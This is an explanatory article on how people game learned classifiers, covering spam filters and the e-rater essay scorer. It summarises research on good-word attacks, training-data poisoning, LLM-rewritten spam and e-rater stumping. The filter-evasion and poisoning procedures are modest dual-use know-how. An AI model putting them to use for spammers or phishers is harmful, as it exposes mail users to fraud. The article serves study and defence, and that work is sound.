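# Strategic adaptation to learned classifiers: why spam filters and automated essay scorers degrade when people optimise against them

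## What a classifier learns, and why the people it scores may undo it

A classifier is a rule that assigns a category or a score to something based on properties a computer can measure. Spam filters are classifiers, and so, in a broad sense, are automated essay scorers, which output a number. Programs derive most of these rules from past cases for which people have supplied the right answer. The rules often work well until a filter decides which mail reaches an inbox, or a scorer helps decide who passes an exam. Senders and writers then have a reason to change whatever the rule measures. Such changes are called strategic adaptation, and they can make a classifier much less accurate than it was in testing.

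### One email and one essay

Before a spam filter can classify an email such as "Hi George, can we move Thursday's meeting to three?", software has to turn it into features, which are measured properties such as whether the word "meeting" occurs or what share of the words are "free". The filter uses these to predict the email's label, which is either spam or legitimate. For a 400-word school essay with five spelling mistakes, the features might be the word count, the number of spelling mistakes and the average word length, and the label is the essay's quality. Quality can't be counted the way words can, so developers usually use a human grader's mark instead.

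Training means fitting a rule to labelled examples. One set of such examples, Spambase, from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, has 4,601 emails and 57 features. Naive Bayes, a simple method, fits its rule largely by counting. Suppose that 410 of 1,000 training emails are spam, and that "meeting" occurs in 10 of those and in 190 of the 590 legitimate ones. The word is then about thirteen times as common in legitimate mail, so the filter divides the odds of spam by thirteen whenever it occurs. The filter treats every other feature the same way, as a separate piece of evidence, and multiplies the results. An essay scorer more often fits weights. It might start at 1 point, add 0.6 for every hundred words and subtract 0.1 for every spelling mistake, because those weights give scores closest to the graders' marks on the training essays. A 400-word essay with five spelling mistakes would get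 2.9.

Deployment means using the rule on new cases that nobody has labelled. Retraining means fitting the rule again on newer data and deploying the result. Both assume that the process producing the data is independent of what the data miner does. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) note in *Adversarial Classification* that nearly all such methods make this assumption. It can easily fail for the essay formula, since anyone who learns of the formula can add two hundred words of padding and gain 1.2 points.

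### Prediction without production

Training finds features that occur with a label often enough to help predict it, regardless of why they occur together. In the Spambase dataset, the word "george" and the telephone area code 650 both indicate legitimate mail, though neither makes a message legitimate. The association exists only because the legitimate messages came from the filed work and personal mail of particular people. The dataset's documentation recommends such words for a personal filter but warns that a general-purpose one would have to ignore them or draw on a much wider collection of mail.

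*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with more at stake. Studies have found that the number of books in the parents' home correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so a college could in theory use it to choose students. But books are cheap, and parents who know about the rule can buy books nobody will read. Hardt and colleagues point out that keeping the rule secret is a weak defence, since information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

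An association in the training data can therefore be real, and useful for years, yet stop holding once people act on it.

### Two ways for the data to change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it is used on. Two kinds often occur together. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the frequency of each value of the features x, while each value still indicates the same thing about the label y. Concept shift (also called concept drift) is a change in P(y | x), the probability of each label given the features. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) adds label shift, a change in how common each label is, such as a rise in the overall share of spam.

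The invented mailbox above shows the difference. In the second row of the table, the office starts holding more meetings. In the third, spammers have noticed the filter and added "meeting" to 190 messages that lacked it.

| 1,000 emails | With "meeting" | Spam among these | Without "meeting" | Spam among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 400 (50%) |
| More meetings | 600 | 30 (5%) | 400 | 200 (50%) |
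| Spammers add the word | 390 | 200 (51%) | 610 | 210 (34%) |

More meetings do the filter no harm, because the word becomes three times as common but remains exactly as informative. After the spammers' change, the word is a mild sign of spam, but a filter that still divides the odds of spam by thirteen treats it as strong evidence that a message is legitimate. The third row also fits the textbook categories badly. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) defines concept shift as a change in P(y | x) while P(x), the frequencies of the features, stays the same, but people adapt by altering their features, so P(x) changes too.

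Covariate shift can make a classifier less accurate, because a rule fitted to limited data may be accurate only where it had plenty of examples. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) describes how a credit model can get worse even if the relation between borrowers' features and default stays the same, because new applicants come from a part of the feature space that the training data hardly covered. The framework first checks for changes in the mix of borrowers and for covariate shift, and attributes only the remaining deterioration to the model itself.

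A shift in the features is harder to distinguish from concept shift, a change in how features relate to labels, when new cases have feature values that never occurred in training. The old data then provide no relation to compare with the new one, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift becomes ill-defined. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares the relation only on feature values that the old and new data share, and counts losses on other values as a shift in the features. This difficulty matters in practice for strategic adaptation because a spammer trying to get past a filter may well end up with a message unlike anything in the training set.

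*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* shows that merely introducing a predictor into a decision can cause concept shift, even if nobody changes a feature. If a school tutors the pupils a model flags as likely to fail, the features that got them flagged will predict failure less well next year. Deployment causes this shift too, but through the school's actions rather than anything the pupils do to change their scores.

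### Causes, effects and confounders

We can't tell from counts alone why some associations survive people's efforts and others don't, so the usual tool is a diagram with arrows. An arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B, so A is a cause of B and B is an effect of A. Three small diagrams cover most of the associations a classifier might rely on.

```
spelling mistakes → essay quality

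message is spam → sales talk in the text

books at home ← parents' interest in learning → success at school
```

In the essay diagram, the feature is a cause of the label, because correcting the spelling makes the essay a little better. In the spam diagram, the feature is an effect of the label, because people who want to sell something write sales talk. The books diagram has a confounder, an unmeasured variable that influences both the feature and the label. This diagram is a guess at why books predict success, and it is probably incomplete, since some children do read the books. All three arrangements leave an association in the training data, and a program that only fits associations will use any of them.

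They come apart under intervention, which means setting a variable from outside, in place of the process that normally determines it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, write each variable as an equation in its causes plus some noise. To intervene on a variable is to strike out its equation and put a fixed value there instead. Everything downstream of the variable can change as a result. Its own causes stay as they were. The parents with the attic have intervened on the number of books, and for their household the diagram now looks like this:

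```
bulk purchase → books at home

parents' interest in learning → success at school
```

The parents' interest no longer determines the number of books, and that link was what made the number informative. Observing two hundred books in a house is different from putting them there, but the classifier receives the same number in both cases. The number loses a little of its value as evidence if only a few families add books this way, and nearly all of it if most do.

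### Learning to program, or looking as if one had

For the people who run a classifier, the most important distinction is between gaming and improvement. Gaming is adaptation that raises the score without improving the label, while improvement is adaptation that makes the label itself better. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that uses a classifier to filter job applicants. One of its features is how much an applicant has contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and help to write. Applicants find out and contribute more. This is improvement if the extra work makes them better engineers, and gaming if it only raises their scores.

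That depends on which way the arrow points.

```
contributions → skill

skill → contributions
```

If contributing teaches people to program, the applicants' extra work makes them more skilled, and the company's rule has done some good. But if skilled people merely tend to contribute more, the extra work does not make the applicants more skilled. The company cannot tell which is true from its old records alone, because in either case they would show that applicants with more contributions were better engineers.

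Both arrows are probably there, and how much applicants learn depends on the work they do. Months spent on a difficult piece of code may well teach them something. Fifty corrections of typing errors in other people's documentation will not teach them much, yet they score fifty times as high on a feature that counts contributions. In the standard model, people choose their best response, which is the change with the greatest benefit from the score after subtracting the effort it takes. If applicants behave this way, we should expect many of them to correct typing errors.

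Other cases are clearer. In the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, Podimata (2025) counts taking out more credit cards as gaming, because it leaves a borrower no more creditworthy, and likewise changing schools to get a higher class rank. Studying more to get over an admission threshold is improvement. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not make them more productive, so intuition can mislead here. They also concede that "gaming" and "improvement" carry a moral judgement, usually from the standpoint of whoever runs the system. An applicant whom a crude rule would wrongly turn away may have a good reason to game it. These informal definitions will do for now, but an exact one has to compare a person's label after adapting with what it would otherwise have been.

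### From central banks to spam filters

The idea is older than machine learning. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, and each chose the measure of money that had so far tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), his own account, calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Robert Lucas supplied the analysis in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), which argues that the equations in an economic model summarise decisions people make in the light of current policy,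 so a new policy changes the equations. One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Producers who see their prices rise cannot tell at once whether demand for their own goods has grown or all prices are going up, so they produce more. Past data will then show inflation and output rising together. But if a government keeps inflation permanently higher, producers come to expect it and the extra output disappears. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique. Lucas granted that forecasters who keep refitting their equations predict the near future well, but denied that this success showed they could predict the effects of a new policy.

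Computer scientists began to study the problem seriously in 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who is penalised for every change to a message. Hardt and colleagues adapted the model to applicants, whose interests need not conflict with the institution's. For example, a good college and a good student both gain when the college admits the student. Goodhart has since applied his own law to the subject in a paper with Hennessy. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023) studies a statistician who fits a model to honest historical data and then has to use it on people who alter their figures because they know the formula.

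This raises three questions. How do people's responses to a classifier break the relation between a feature and its label, in mail, in essays and in general? Can retraining on newer data repair that relation, or does each new rule only prompt another round of changes? Which features stay informative once everyone knows they count?

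## How senders changed their mail to pass spam filters

Spam is a convenient case to start with because public archives hold millions of old messages, and researchers can rerun old filters on them. Spammers also have a clear motive to change their mail, since they earn nothing from a message that nobody sees and can reword it with little effort.

### How a naive Bayes filter scores a message

As in the mailbox example, a naive Bayes filter multiplies the overall odds of spam by a ratio for each word, which compares how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The method is "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another within spam, and likewise within legitimate mail. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

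```
log odds of spam = log [ P(spam) / P(legitimate) ]
                 + sum over words of log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]
```

Each word has a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. Whoever runs the filter chooses the threshold, and a lower one blocks more spam but also more legitimate mail.

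Suppose a spammer sends the words "cheap watches click" to the invented mailbox from the previous section, where 410 of 1,000 training emails were spam. The filter blocks any email with a total above 2.2, which means odds of about nine to one that it is spam. The table uses natural logarithms and leaves out words that don't appear in the email, which have a small effect in the full formula.

| | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Weight | Running total |
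|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | | | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| "cheap" | 20% | 1% | +3.0 | 2.6 |
| "watches" | 5% | 0.5% | +2.3 | 4.9 |
| "click" | 30% | 5% | +1.8 | 6.7 |
| "meeting" | 2.4% | 32% | −2.6 | 4.1 |
| "Thursday" | 2% | 12% | −1.8 | 2.3 |
| "attached" | 4% | 20% | −1.6 | 0.7 |

The three words of the offer total 6.7, or odds of more than 800 to one that the message is spam, so the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" and "Thursday" does not lower the total enough to get the message through. Adding "attached" as well lowers it to 0.7, and the filter lets the message through. The odds are still two to one that it is spam, but a filter that blocked mail at those odds would also block many legitimate messages.

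Adding text about a Thursday meeting underneath an advertisement for watches is pure gaming, because the offer itself has not changed. A person would find the combination odd, but the filter cannot detect this because it weighs each word separately.

### Good words

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many innocent words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam past realistic filters. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that volunteers at Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 messages from the first week of May 2004. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but fits them all together. Lowd and Meek set both thresholds so that the filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high figure that they put down partly to labelling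 errors.

A spammer who gets no feedback has to guess which words to add to a message. Random dictionary words backfired, because so much spam already contained them that they had become a mild sign of spam. Common English words helped, but it took between about 850 and 2,100 of them. Words that were frequent in ordinary English text but rare in a public archive of spam worked better. With the best lists of these, it took 112 words to beat a naive Bayes filter and 149 to beat a maximum entropy filter. Much depended on which English text was used, though. The list that beat naive Bayes with 112 words was drawn from Reuters news articles, and it needed 735 words against maximum entropy.

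Spammers with an account on the service can send test messages to themselves. Lowd and Meek's procedure starts with one message that gets through and one that the filter blocks, and changes the first into the second one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The resulting message is just over the spam threshold. The spammer then tests each word in the dictionary by adding it alone to this message, and any word that gets the message delivered is a good word. A longer procedure finds the strongest good words.

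| | Test messages needed | Added words, naive Bayes | Added words, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess without feedback | none | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found | about 3,000 to 4,000 | 59 | 20 |
| Strongest good words | about 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

Before any attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was easier to beat with test messages because some of its words had very large weights. Anyone comparing the two on old mail would have picked the more vulnerable filter. How many test messages are worth sending depends on how much spam they help get through. Lowd and Meek reckon that 100,000 would be reasonable for getting ten million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only a thousand accounts.

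Retraining was the only defence that worked in Lowd and Meek's study. Padding spam with words from the lists of strongest words had reduced the amount of blocked spam by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek then padded the spam in a separate set of 5,000 messages with the same kind of words and retrained the filters on that set, giving the new examples extra weight. Both filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the spam in the final test was padded from the same lists as the retraining spam, so the experiment shows only recovery from a known trick. If a spammer keeps finding new words, the outcome depends on whether the spammer or the filter adapts faster, and Lowd and Meek could only "assume (and hope!)" that it would be the filter.

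### Why a trick that beats one filter may fail against another

In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu added between 10 and 400 words to a very short advertisement for a spyware remover, making a thousand versions of each length. They tested these on two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. With 100 common English words added, SpamBayes classified 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate and was unsure about the rest. CRM114 caught every version at every length. One likely reason is that CRM114 uses sequences of words as well as single words, and randomly ordered common words form few sequences that occur in legitimate mail.

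Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement hardly helped. It still let through 735 versions with 100 added words and every version with 200. This fits with Lowd and Meek's result, because the original contained none of the added words, and a filter must be trained on spam containing such words before it stops treating them as signs of legitimate mail.

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports the criticism that this experiment's test emails had hardly any headers, the lines that record a message's sender and route. Most real filters use headers heavily, so the experiment probably made SpamBayes look weaker than it was.

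The case for the filters was strongest where each person had their own. Paul Graham, a programmer who helped popularise this kind of filtering in 2002, reported a year later in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that his filter was still catching over 99.7% of his spam. The spammers' disguises had made it easier to catch, because legitimate mail hardly ever contains "V1agra" and the misspelling soon became even stronger evidence of spam than the word it was meant to hide. Most of the random words spammers added had never occurred in his mail, so they counted for almost nothing. Passages copied from books did not look like spam or much like his own correspondence.

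Graham had argued earlier, in a passage Graham-Cumming quotes, that the words that could outweigh a sales pitch are the names of the recipient's friends and the terms the recipient uses at work. These words differ between recipients, and a spammer cannot easily find them out. The word "george" in the Spambase dataset is an example.

His 99.7% comes from one man's mail, and he had been seeing spam designed to beat such filters for only a couple of months. His argument about private vocabulary holds up better than the number. It also helps explain why Lowd and Meek's attacks worked so well. They had too few labelled messages per volunteer to build personal filters, so they trained a single filter for everybody. A shared filter can learn from a trick as soon as a few users report it, but a spammer who finds thirty good words that work against the filter can use them on all its users.

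Private vocabulary protects only against added good words. Everyone gets much the same spam, so personal filters largely agree about which words are bad. Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues took advantage of this in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (2007). They automatically replaced suspicious words in 100 spam messages with synonyms, or with lookalike spellings where no synonym would do. The number that got past DSPAM, a filter that relies mainly on words, rose from 25 to 56. It rose from 15 to 23 for Gmail, and from 25 to 32 for SpamAssassin, a free filter that combines word statistics with handwritten rules and lists of known spam links. Many of the messages contained a link that was enough by itself to get them blocked. Graham had expected this, since the link is how a spammer gets paid and so is the hardest part to change.

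### Spoiling the training data

Retraining gives spammers another way to interfere, because the filter then learns partly from messages they wrote. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried this on SpamBayes in 2008. Their attack emails contained a very long list of ordinary words. Users would correctly label such an email as spam, and a filter that retrains on it learns that ordinary words are signs of spam and starts to block legitimate mail. The aim is to make the filter such a nuisance that its owner turns it off, letting all the spam through.

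About 100 attack emails in a training set of 10,000, or 1%, were enough to make SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack was less subtle than it sounds, because the emails were built from a list of 90,000 words. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as much text as all the ordinary mail combined. A limit on email length should stop most of them.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a more general defence. Before learning from a message, the program trains small trial filters with and without it, and discards the message if including it makes the trial filter clearly worse. This caught every dictionary email without rejecting any ordinary spam. It failed against a narrower attack, in which a company bidding for a contract sends the customer spam full of its rivals' names and products so that the customer's filter will send their bids to the spam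 folder. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message could change how the filter classified it in 60% of trials. The defence missed these emails because they do no harm it could measure until the rival's bid arrives.

Graham-Cumming had tried a different kind of poisoning, flooding a filter with made-up words to dilute its evidence about real ones. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 more pieces of spam delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable". That seems fair for attempts to ruin a whole filter, but too optimistic for an attack on one particular message.

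### Which tricks died out

To find out what spammers did in practice, researchers used archives of spam and SpamAssassin's rules, each of which tests for a single trick, such as a subject line written all in capitals. Calton Pu and Steve Webb published the first large study in 2006, using more than 1.4 million spam messages from the previous three years. According to Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), 48% of the 495 tricks that Pu and Webb tracked died out or nearly did, 13% persisted, and 39% showed no simple pattern. Irwin and Friedman repeated the exercise on 169,274 other messages and got 51%, 31% and 18% in the same categories. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman had to invent some, and the difference between 13% and 31% may be due to the criteria rather than the spam. Both studies found that about half of the tricks died out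 or nearly did.

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), examined whether filters had caused spammers to change their mail. They ran six SpamAssassin releases, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010. For every release except the last, which was too recent to judge, the newly added rules matched less and less spam after the release date. After rules against them appeared, fake Outlook message numbers fell from 23% of spam to 1%, and subject lines in capitals fell from 13% to 1%. Other features became more common despite the rules. Illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5%, and signs that a message came from a computer with a temporary internet address rose from 1% to 7%, perhaps because spammers were sending from hijacked home computers and could not easily hide it.

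Some of the decline would have happened anyway. Developers write rules against tricks that are common at the time, and a trick at its peak is likely to become rarer whether or not anyone writes a rule. There is also direct evidence that many spammers paid little attention to the rules. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), a post on the blog jmason.ie, follows one rule that matched 17% of the project's spam collection and no legitimate mail. Anybody could read the rule in SpamAssassin's public code from May 2004. It worked about as well as ever until the official release that September, then declined slowly, and was still catching a good share of spam the following May. The post speculates that many spammers used pirated software they could not update, and that those who did adapt cared more about AOL's filters, which covered many more people.

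In Guerra and colleagues' data, about 40% of the spam from 2010 matched more rules in an older release of the filter than in the newest one. Spam in any year was a mixture of new tricks and very old ones, because it came from many senders who adapted at different speeds or not at all.

The words in spam changed more slowly than the tricks spammers used. Karlberger and colleagues compared spam from different months in 2006 and found that, on average, about 80 of the 100 most frequent words in one month were among the top 100 in another. This makes sense, since a spammer can easily drop a fake message number but still has to mention what is for sale. Over longer periods the topics changed too, though not necessarily because of filters. Wang, Irani and Pu, in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (2013), found that business news was the leading topic until 2004, and that medical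 products and then fake account notices later took over.

Some spammers stopped trying to manipulate word weights and attacked the parser, the part of the program that splits a message into words. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, thought that adding random words had been "a glorious waste of time", but that newer methods, such as putting the text in a picture, had made many adaptive filters ineffective. Retraining a word filter cannot help if the message contains no words to learn from, so somebody has to give the filter new features first. It is less clear how widespread image spam was, since fewer than 5% of the spam messages in Wang and colleagues' archive had an image attached.

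### Machine-written spam

In 2003 Graham thought that only rewriting the whole message in less suspicious language was likely to work against filters like his. He did not expect spammers to bother, because their software could insert or misspell words but could not rewrite a text, which he wrote "would take AI."

Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, estimate that by April 2025 large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, were writing at least 51% of spam and at least 14% of emails that impersonate a colleague or business partner to obtain money. Because programs that detect machine-written text make mistakes, the researchers first ran theirs on emails from before ChatGPT's launch, when almost any detection had to be a false alarm. Attackers mostly used the models to polish their wording and to produce many versions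 of the same message. The study only included emails that Barracuda, a security company, had already caught, so it doesn't measure how much machine-written spam gets past filters.

In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) tested whether a language model could rewrite spam to get past SpamAssassin. They took spam that the filter had caught and asked GPT-3.5, by then an old model, to make it less aggressive and replace spam-like phrases. Of 137 rewritten messages, 101 (74%) got through. Replacing suspicious words one at a time, using a list, got none through. Rewriting cost about 0.17 cents per email, so Graham's objection that rewriting spam would be too much work no longer applies.

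But those messages had almost no headers, and without the headers SpamAssassin missed 91% of the spam even before it was rewritten. When Josten and Weis left the original headers in place, only 107 of 1,135 rewritten messages (9%) got through. The spam was also nearly twenty years old. A language model can evidently defeat the part of a filter that weighs words, but in this test that part contributed little to catching spam.

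Results for large providers vary widely. Teesside University reports a test of 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4, in which Yahoo blocked 90%, Gmail let 86% through and Outlook let 96% through. So few emails do not produce the volume or complaints of a spam campaign, so the test leaves out much of the evidence a large provider normally uses. It may more closely resemble an attack by a criminal who writes to a few chosen victims.

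Language models may also weaken the protection that Graham saw in private vocabulary. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a program looked up each of 7,700 participants on the web and wrote them a tailored email. Almost three times as many people clicked as with generic phishing emails, and personalising the messages cost very little. The experiment measured clicks, not whether the emails got past filters. Still, a program that can find out where people work and what they do there can also guess some of the words that their filters associate with legitimate mail.

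### Judging the sender

Since wording is easy to change, it makes sense for a filter to rely more on who sent the message. The sender's address was long a poor guide because anyone could put any address on an email. Three standards now make forging an address harder. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check. DMARC checks whether the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the address the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails.

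Gmail has required all three since February 2024 from anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal accounts. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* announces stricter enforcement from November 2025, including rejection of some messages. It also tells these senders to keep the share of their mail that recipients report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%.

Authentication ties each message to a domain, so complaints about one message count against the next, and this record forms the sender's reputation. It does not show that a message is honest, because a spammer can register a new domain and sign everything sent from it. Google adds up the mail from all of a domain's subdomains and permanently classes a domain as a bulk sender once it has qualified, so senders cannot get around the rules by spreading messages over subdomains or slowing down for a while. Adding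 the word "meeting" to an advertisement does not help much either, because recipients still have just as much reason to complain.

Google's figures suggest that senders have responded. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (2023) reports that an earlier, looser requirement had cut the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users by 75%. *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, by the email authentication company Valimail, cites a later Google figure of 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. Both figures measure unauthenticated messages rather than spam, so a spammer who starts signing messages lowers the count just as a legitimate newsletter does.

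Google says Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day (SiliconANGLE, 2023). At that volume, a 99.9% success rate would still let through about 15 million a day.

### Fixed filters and maintained filters

Spam filters degrade when nobody updates them. Guerra and colleagues identified one type of spam that was rare in the early years of their archive and became the most common after 2004. The SpamAssassin rules of 2002, 2003 and 2004 caught at most 7% of it, while those of 2007 and 2009 caught 99% or more. Anyone still using the 2004 rules a few years later would have missed most of their spam, even though the program itself had not changed.

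A spam filter can stay effective if its developers keep updating it. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found that SpamAssassin's effectiveness did not change substantially over two years, although both the filter and the spam did. This took a lot of work. The January 2007 release had 636 rules, of which 367 were new, and the developers had removed 231 old ones. Filters that learn from examples instead need a constant supply of newly labelled mail, which volunteers provided at Hotmail. Since 2024, some of the work has also fallen to shops and newsletters, which have to authenticate their mail and watch their complaint rates to reach people who asked to hear from them.

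## How writers raised automated essay scores without writing better

People who sit a writing exam submit only an essay or two, so they cannot experiment as freely as spammers. But they can learn a good deal about the scorer beforehand, because the Educational Testing Service (ETS) has published the features that its scorer, e-rater, uses. ETS is the American organisation behind the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school, and the TOEFL, a test of English. It has used e-rater since 1999, and its own researchers were among the first to try to fool it.

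### What e-rater measures

Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a version that computes ten features of an essay.

| Feature | How e-rater measures it |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style (four features) | Errors and faults of style, relative to the number of words |
| Organisation | How much of a standard five-paragraph essay it finds: an introduction, three main points with support, and a conclusion |
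| Development | The average length of those parts |
| Vocabulary | How rare the words are |
| Word length | The average number of letters per word |
| Topic vocabulary (two features) | How closely the words match those in earlier essays on the same question, at each mark and at the top mark |

The program puts the features on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how much essays differ on that feature. It then adds them up with weights:

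```
z = (value of the feature − average) / standard deviation
score = a + b × (w1·z1 + w2·z2 + ... + w10·z10)
```

ETS usually fits the weights to human raters' marks by regression, then sets a and b so that the scores have the same average and spread as a human rater's. Organisation and development generally got the largest weights. The two topic features accounted for only 15% of the total on average, so the words an essay used about its subject had little effect on its score. None of the ten features depends on whether the argument makes sense.

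The way e-rater measures errors favours long essays. For each error feature, it counts the errors, adds one, divides by the number of words and takes a logarithm. Attali and Burstein add the one because many essays have no errors of a given kind, and a plain rate would be zero for all of them. A flawless essay of 400 words therefore gets a better value than a flawless essay of 200. A writer who makes five errors in 400 words and then pastes in the whole essay again lowers the measured rate from 1.5% to about 1.4%. e-rater checks for repetition separately, but repetition still slightly improves the error features.

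### Agreement on honest essays

Developers mostly judge a scorer by how well it agrees with human raters, and by that standard e-rater does well. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (2014), a collection of ETS research summaries edited by Wendler and Bridgeman, gives correlations for GRE essays that argue a position on an issue. The correlation was 0.74 between two human raters and about 0.79 between a human rater and e-rater, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Other scorers have had similar results. In 2012 Time reported a University of Akron study in which human readers and several programs gave roughly the same marks to some 22,000 essays by high school students. Les Perelman, a long-standing critic of machine scoring at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), disputes that study in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024), objecting that half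 of the samples were single paragraphs rather than essays.

Attali and Burstein themselves warn against relying on such figures. They point out that a scorer that only counted words would agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, and "clearly, such a system is not valid".

Word counts predict marks so well partly because exams are timed. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* combines data from several exams. Length accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in marks when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. People who write well under pressure also tend to write more, so a long exam essay is a fairly good sign of a good writer unless the writer is padding it. Length is a poor guide to the quality of anything written outside an exam. According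 to Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, a supporter of machine scoring once ran Lincoln's 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early scorers and got only 2s and 3s.

In honest essays, the features also tend to rise and fall together. Good writers produce more text with fewer errors and a wider vocabulary, so many different formulas will give them high marks. Attali and Burstein found that one fixed set of weights agreed with human raters about as well as weights fitted separately for each question. This is convenient for ETS, but it means that good agreement doesn't show that a formula measures what raters care about. Someone writing for the machine breaks the pattern by adding length or rare words without adding ideas. An evaluation that includes no such essays can't show what will happen when people start writing them.

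On ordinary essays, e-rater was still about as useful as a second human rater. Monaghan and Bridgeman (2005), in *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores*, describe a test with 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing section twice. The test used their scores from one sitting to predict the scores human raters gave them in the other. With one human rater per essay, the prediction was within half a point for 72.9% of people. Adding a second human rater raised this to 76.6%, and adding e-rater instead raised it to 77.7%. Monaghan and Bridgeman grant that "clever nonsense" can fool such systems, and they rely on the human rater to catch it.

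### Stumping e-rater

ETS tested that weakness early on. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues recruited 27 people, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own specialists in writing tests. They received a description of e-rater's general approach, its specific techniques and the cue words it looked for. For each of two GRE questions, they were asked to write one essay that e-rater would mark too high and one that it would mark too low, and to explain why. Two trained raters, who did not know what each writer intended, marked the 63 essays on the usual scale from 1 to 6.

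The year before, the same researchers had compared e-rater with human raters on ordinary GRE essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students, and the results looked very different.

| Marks within one point of each other | Ordinary essays | Essays meant to mislead e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | 99% | 92% |
| e-rater and a human rater | 93% | 65% |

On the essays meant to mislead e-rater, the two human raters' scores correlated at 0.82, while e-rater's scores correlated with each rater's at about 0.4.

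Raising the mark was much easier than lowering it. Of 30 essays that their writers expected e-rater to overrate, e-rater marked 26 higher than the human raters did, eight of them by two points or more. Of the 24 essays meant to be underrated, only 10 were, none by more than two points. The biggest gains came from repeating paragraphs several times, or repeating one paragraph with a new first sentence, a few changed words and the other sentences reordered. E-rater also missed rambling and faulty logic if the essay had relevant words and complex sentences. NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a position statement by an American association of English teachers, adds that e-rater gave some essays the top mark for using key phrases from the question, though their writers merely agreed with an argument they should have analysed. E-rater marked down good writing that had subtle transitions or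 many literary allusions.

People who had a description of the scorer wrote these 63 essays to make it give wrong scores, so the results don't measure how often candidates do such things. But they show that the agreement on ordinary essays depended on the circumstances in which people wrote them.

ETS responded with filters that flag off-topic or repetitive essays, and it limited e-rater's influence on scores. When e-rater was added to GRE scoring in 2008, ETS used it only as a check on a human rater. If the two marks are within half a point, the human mark stands. Otherwise, a second person marks the essay, and the final mark is the average of the two human marks. Nonsense that gets a high mark only from e-rater therefore gains nothing on the GRE. This safeguard is expensive, since ETS expected 41% to 47% of essays still to need a second human rater. Other exams have given e-rater more influence.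 The GMAT, which business schools use, once combined e-rater's score with a human's.

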